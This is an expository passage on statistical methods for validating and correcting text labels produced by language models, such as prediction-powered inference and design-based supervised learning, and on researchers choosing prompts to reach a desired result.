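Given the whole codebook, AMALIA scored within six points of much larger models, but its answers to the separate questions reproduced only about half of that score. Pita concludes that the model probably relied on cues such as moral outrage near a powerful person. GPT-OSS closed the gap on the same texts, so the translation can't be the main cause.

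The agreement Pita started from is less impressive than it looks, because exactly half of the 748 texts are positive according to the reference labels, and a model that answered "yes" every time would have an F1 of 0.667. AMALIA's F1 was only 0.044 higher than that with Portuguese instructions, and it was lower with English ones. The study therefore does not clearly show a model labelling well for the wrong reasons.

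The gap has more than one explanation. AMALIA answered "yes" to question *D*, the simplest of the four, on only 17.9% of the new texts in the main test, although about half of the full collection is positive. Most routes to a positive label need a "yes" to *D*, so this failure alone would greatly lower the combined score. A model might recognise authority in a whole text and still answer this abstract question badly. Pita also acknowledges that a closed gap shows only that a model can reach its labels through the theory's criteria. The model may not do so when it sees the whole codebook.

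The error analysis is more direct evidence. In the main test, AMALIA applied the authority label to 46 texts that all the human annotators had rejected. Three instances of Claude with different instructions, two as readers and one as adjudicator, reviewed these cases. They attributed 36 of the labels to superficial cues or found no identifiable reason for them. Human readers should repeat this check, because the two Claude readers agreed on only 63% of cases before adjudication and no human reviewed the errors.

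Pita's general argument doesn't depend on AMALIA, since the earlier example of supportive rallies shows the same thing. The argument is also consistent with the case against automatic priority for human labels. If those labels may be wrong, matching them is even weaker evidence that the model applied the definition. For example, the human annotators behind Pita's own reference labels had disagreed on 317 of the 374 positive texts.

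How much weight human labels should carry depends on whether they are descriptive or prescriptive. Descriptive labels record people's own views, so a model's output cannot show that they are wrong. In prescriptive work, annotators apply a rule, which takes priority over their labels, and each label is only evidence of how the rule applies. An expert who wrote the rule usually provides better evidence than a crowd worker, because the expert can explain which clause decides the case and correct the codebook if it is unclear.

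### Making the decision

For a rule-based task, the fairest comparison is with the people the researcher would otherwise employ, after their usual training. At least three of them should independently label a random sample, and the researcher should run the alternative annotator test separately for each label. The test doesn't show the direction of errors or whether the model follows the definition, so the researcher should also calculate the prediction bias and check the model's labels on texts where the definition differs from everyday usage.

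An expert should then do the blind review described in the previous section. If the expert sides with the model about as often as with the human labellers, there is little reason to prefer the human labels. If most of the model's errors violate the same clause, the prompt needs revising first.

The decision can differ between labels in the same project. Given the evidence from the health pages, a researcher might let a model judge usefulness but have people judge credibility. The decision also applies only to the model version tested. Bermejo and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo became less accurate on three of their five questions after updates that left its name unchanged.

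A model that passes still makes mistakes. In the example with Ana, Ben and Chloe, a model would have passed with a margin of 0.2 despite contradicting all three people on 14 of the 70 comments they agreed on. If most of those errors were in the same direction, they would distort any count of hateful comments based on the model's labels.

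## Correcting results for labelling errors

Labelling more texts reduces random error but not systematic error. In the example of 1,000 comments, people marked 10% as hateful and the model with the broad prompt marked 16%. If the model labelled 100,000 similar comments, it would again mark about 16%, and the usual 95% confidence interval would narrow to between 15.8% and 16.2%, around the wrong figure.

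The problem is worst for rare categories. With the broad prompt, the model finds 80% of hateful comments (r = 0.80) and wrongly marks 80 of the 900 harmless ones (f = 0.089). If the true share of hateful comments is θ, the share it marks is

p = rθ + f(1 − θ).

In a corpus where 2% of comments are hateful, p = 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.089 × 0.98, or about 0.103. The model marks about five times as many comments as are hateful, and about 85% of the comments it marks are harmless. If hate speech on a platform fell from 10% to 2% of comments, the share the model marks would fall only from 16% to 10%.

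*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the estimate, while a recall of 90% lowers it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum recall.

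### Correcting a share from known error rates

A researcher who knows r and f can solve the equation for the true share:

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to correct disease rates for errors in medical tests. For the corpus above, it gives (0.103 − 0.089)/(0.80 − 0.089), or about 0.02, which matches the true rate.

The result is much less certain than it looks because f is itself an estimate from 900 harmless comments, with a 95% interval of about 7.0% to 10.7%. The corrected share is 4.5% if f is 7.0% and negative if f is 10.7%. Researchers usually report negative estimates as zero. Labelling more comments with the model would not reduce this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and estimated its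 error rates from 164 pairs before correcting results for up to 65,704. The false positive rate was estimated from 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

The formula also assumes that r and f are the same in the corpus as in the sample used to estimate them. They can differ if the texts differ, though a different base rate alone does not change them. Suppose two forums each have 10% hateful comments, and the model wrongly marks 5% of harmless comments on one and 12.8% on the other, where people discuss immigration more. The model marks 12.5% and 19.5% of all comments. Correcting both with the average false positive rate of 8.9% gives about 5% and 15%. The correction widens the false difference between the forums from 7 points to 10, because it divides any remaining error by r − f, which is less than 1.

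Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge model's error rates can depend on which model's answers it grades. On biology questions, r − f for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

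Estimating separate error rates for each group avoids this bias but requires more human labels. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), separate corrections reduced a difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2. With only 48 labelled examples per condition, the interval for the corrected difference included zero, so that difference could not support a conclusion either. For monitoring over time, Dobi and colleagues recommend re-estimating the error rates on samples from the same stream of content.

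### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoids assuming that error rates carry over. People label a random sample of the corpus itself, and the researcher subtracts the model's average error in that sample from its result for the whole corpus. For a share, with N texts in the corpus and n in the labelled sample,

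θ̂ = (1/N) Σ (model's labels in the corpus) − (1/n) Σ (model's label − human label).

The second term is the prediction bias. If the 1,000 comments are a random sample from a corpus of 100,000, the model marks 16% of the corpus and over-labels by 6 points, so the estimate is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. With the strict prompt, the model marks 6% and under-labels by 4 points, so the estimate is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10.

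The approximate 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(s²(model − human)/n + s²(model)/N),

where the first variance is that of the differences between model and human labels and the second is that of the model's labels. Because N is usually large, the first term dominates. These are the margins for the two prompts, in percentage points:

| | Broad prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model marks | 16% | 6% |
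| Corrected share | 10% | 10% |
| Margin with the 1,000 human labels alone | ±1.86 | ±1.86 |
| Margin with prediction-powered inference | ±1.94 | ±1.51 |
| Margin with PPI++ | ±1.52 | ±1.47 |

With the broad prompt, the corrected interval is slightly wider than the one from the human labels alone, so the 100,000 model labels have made the estimate worse. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the model's labels a weight λ:

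θ̂ = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in the corpus − model's share in the sample).

A weight of 0 ignores the model's labels, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The data determine the best weight, which is about 0.47 for the broad prompt and 0.77 for the strict one. In large samples, the result is essentially never worse than one from human labels alone, but the gain can be modest. Here, the model's 100,000 labels narrow the interval about as much as 500 to 600 more human labels would.

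This correction can use an inaccurate model, but it requires that the labelled texts are a random sample of the corpus, that the model and prompt are the same for the sample and the corpus, and that the human labels are right. The researcher should also have chosen the prompt on a separate development set. The average error applies only to the corpus in which it was measured. For example, subtracting 6 points from the 10.3% in the corpus with little hate speech would give 4.3%, more than twice the true share.

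### Correcting a regression

Many studies use labels in a regression, for example to test whether anonymous accounts post more hate speech than named ones. If the language model wrongly labels posts as hate speech more often for one group than for the other, the regression will show a difference that does not exist. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

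Their method, design-based supervised learning, corrects each text's label before the regression:

1. **Draw texts for human labelling with known probabilities.** The probability πᵢ can differ between texts, so flagged comments can be more likely to enter the sample, but it must be above zero for every text.
2. **Predict the human label.** A small statistical model learns from the labelled texts to estimate ĝᵢ, the expected human label, from the language model's label and other information. Each text's prediction comes from a version trained without it.
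3. **Correct the predictions.** With Rᵢ = 1 for texts that people labelled and 0 for the rest, the corrected label is Ỹᵢ = ĝᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − ĝᵢ).
4. **Run the regression** on Ỹᵢ.

Suppose people label 1% of comments, and the model predicts 0.7 for one of them. If nobody labels that comment, its value stays 0.7. If a person labels it "not hateful", its value becomes 0.7 − 0.7/0.01 = −69.3. This value is meaningless as a label for one comment, but each labelled comment represents 100, and the errors cancel on average across the corpus. The correction works even when the model's errors differ between groups.

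Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. On one about misinformation, the language model was 77.6% accurate and its uncorrected estimate of the share was off by 9.0 points. The uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true share in only 0.6% of simulations. Correction with 100 human labels raised this to 96.2% and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a toxicity dataset, where the model was only 56.6% accurate, the correction removed the bias but had a typical error only slightly smaller than that of human labels alone (4.9 points compared with 5.0).

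Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found design-based supervised learning more accurate than prediction-powered inference in most comparisons. But on some datasets, design-based supervised learning gave anomalous estimates that they could not explain or predict. It is therefore worth also running the regression on the human labels alone and treating a large difference between the two estimates as a warning.

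Precision depends mainly on the number of human labels, so a percentage of the corpus is a poor guide to how many are needed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts label 5% to 10% of the corpus, which is 50 to 100 texts in a corpus of 1,000 but 50,000 to 100,000 in a corpus of a million.

### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

*Large Language Model Hacking*, by Baumann and colleagues, is the largest test of what happens without such corrections. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models for 37 tasks in 21 social science datasets, with five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one of two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with a model's labels and compared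 the conclusions at the 5% significance level.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant difference where human labels show none | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| No significant difference where human labels show one | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
| Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Overall rate of wrong conclusions | 31.2% | 50.3% | 52.6% |

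The best models reached wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time. Random labels lead to wrong conclusions 52.6% of the time, so the smallest models were hardly better than chance. These overall rates give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels.

High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. In one task, a configuration with a weighted F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Neither close agreement among human labellers nor a pass on the alternative annotator test guaranteed sound conclusions. When a model's labels revealed a real difference and its correct direction, the estimated size was still off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

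Some of the errors are minor. The reference is a significance test on human labels, so a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with the model's counts as an error. Error rates approached 70% for results near the significance threshold, but they were also high further from it. The study has no second set of human labels, so it cannot show how often a different team of people would have reached a different conclusion. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which makes the reference labels cleaner than most human labels. The models tested, of which GPT-4o was the strongest overall, are well behind those of late 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the study on current ones.

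### Choosing prompts to get a result

A researcher who wants a particular result can try several combinations of model and prompt and publish the one that produces it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

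These figures depend on how many combinations of model and prompt are tried. With 18 models and at least five prompts, there were at least 90 combinations per hypothesis, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time. But limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false positive for 69.7% of hypotheses. A reader of the final article would see only one model and one prompt, both reasonable.

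Prompts with labelled examples were somewhat less risky than zero-shot prompts, and detailed prompts were somewhat less risky than brief ones. Prompt style explained less than 1% of the variation in errors that the researchers could account for, but changing the prompt could still change the conclusion about an individual hypothesis. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results of every combination tried.

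There seems to be no published rebuttal, but Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a stricter remedy in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. The researcher registers the prompt and analysis, then runs them on the first eligible model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance. They tested 11 configurations with 20 models on two tasks with known answers. One was to find AI-written texts among peer reviews from 2020, which should contain none. The other was to judge which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, which should be the second day half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect, the next model failed to repeat it in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second.

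The second figure is weak evidence. A false effect on the food diaries meant that a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. A model that guessed at random would do that 31% of the time, so it would fail to repeat the effect in 69% of cases even if nobody had manipulated anything. The protocol also does not remove unintentional errors, since a prompt that over-labels with every model will over-label with the next one too.

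### Twenty-one ways to use human labels

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using a limited number of human labels to reduce wrong conclusions. They had humans label random texts, texts the model had labelled with low confidence, or texts it was predicted to label wrongly. They then used the human labels alone, added model labels for the remaining texts, or combined human and model labels using a statistical correction. This gives nine strategies, six of which use model labels. For those six, they chose the model at random, always used GPT-4o, or used the model that did best on the human-labelled texts. The six strategies therefore give 18 techniques, and the three that use only human labels bring the total to 21.

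Mixing human and model labels without a correction gave false positive rates of 30% to 38%, compared with about 10% for 100 human labels and no model. Confidence-driven inference, a method related to prediction-powered inference that sends texts the model is likely to have mislabelled to people, lowered the rate to the intended 5%, also with 100 human labels. Design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. But the corrections raised the rate of missed or reversed real differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixing. The method of choosing texts made little difference. Picking the model that did best on the labelled texts lowered the overall rate by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

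Corrected analyses miss more real effects partly because their intervals are wider, which reflects the uncertainty that remains with only 100 human labels. Uncorrected model labels give narrow intervals, so analyses that use them detect many real differences but also many false ones.

Using 1,000 human labels without any model gave the best result overall, with about 20% of conclusions wrong. The theory behind PPI++ concerns large samples and a different estimator, so this result need not contradict it. The datasets were also small, with at most 10,000 texts each in the analysis, so 1,000 human labels covered between 10% and 70% of each dataset and the model's labels could add little information. A researcher with a million texts and a fairly accurate model has more to gain from a correction. With a few thousand texts, labelling a large random sample by hand may be simpler and just as precise.

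### Bounds for ambiguous texts

All these corrections assume that each text has one right label. Nakamura and colleagues, who found that models and people tend to disagree about the same texts, propose bounds that drop this assumption for ambiguous ones. Let Aᵢ be 1 if the codebook allows more than one defensible label for text i and 0 otherwise, and let Ŷᵢ be the label it received. The share of positive texts then lies between

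(1/N) Σ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ and (1/N) Σ [(1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ + Aᵢ].

The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as negative, and the upper bound counts every one as positive. Suppose a model marks 110 of 1,000 comments as hateful, and 80 comments are ambiguous, including 30 of those it marked. That leaves 110 − 30 = 80 unambiguous comments marked as hateful, so the lower bound is 80/1,000 = 8%. Adding the 80 ambiguous comments gives an upper bound of 160/1,000 = 16%. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of ambiguous texts.

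Reviewing a whole corpus for ambiguity would be as much work as labelling it. Nakamura and colleagues therefore use disagreement among several models to predict which texts are ambiguous, have people check a random subset, and correct the predictions as in design-based supervised learning:

Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ/Pr(Sᵢ = 1))(Aᵢ − Âᵢ).

Here Âᵢ is the prediction from the models' disagreement, and Sᵢ is 1 for texts that people checked. If disagreement suggests that 12% of texts are ambiguous but the checks show that estimate is 4 points too high, the bounds are 8 points apart.

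The basic version assumes that all unambiguous texts have the right label. If every model over-labels the same harmless comments, the models will not disagree, and both bounds will be too high. Prediction-powered inference would catch that error, so the two methods complement each other. Reviewers should also treat doubtful texts as ambiguous, because missing an ambiguous text can make the bounds too narrow, while including a clear one only makes them wider. For a concept such as emotive rhetoric, where the three students split on about 70% of texts, counting every split as ambiguity would put the bounds about 70 points apart, and a clearer codebook would be more useful than any bounds.

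### Corrections follow the human labellers' rule

A correction moves the result towards the labels that people gave, whatever rule they applied. Suppose people label the same random sample of 1,000 comments twice. Under a definition limited to protected characteristics they mark 10% as hateful, and under one that covers insults to any person or group they mark 20%. A model has marked 16% of both the sample and the corpus. Measured against the first set of labels it over-labels by 6 points, and against the second it under-labels by 4:

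| Rule the people applied | Model's share | Average error | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on protected characteristics | 16% | +6 points | 10% |
| Insults to any person or group | 16% | −4 points | 20% |

Both corrected figures are sound estimates of different quantities. The same applies to the protest reports, where the share labelled as protests ranged from 5.5% to 72.0% depending on the definition and the model. Researchers could use human labels to correct each model's errors under each definition, but not to decide which definition a study of protest should use.

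Ambiguity-aware bounds do not cover this uncertainty either, because they depend on a particular codebook. One edition of the Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook includes labour strikes and the other excludes them. A strike is therefore a clear case under both and would not widen the bounds under either, although the two totals would differ.

The corrections also reproduce the labellers' mistakes. If 2% of comments are hateful and people also mark 2% of the harmless ones as hateful, prediction-powered inference will give an estimate of about 4%. A small sample from careful labellers with a clear codebook can therefore be more useful than a large one from hurried workers. When the definition is in dispute, people can label the same random sample under each version, and the researcher can report a corrected estimate for each. The researcher can use one set of model labels for all the versions,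 although a separate prompt for each definition will usually give narrower confidence intervals.
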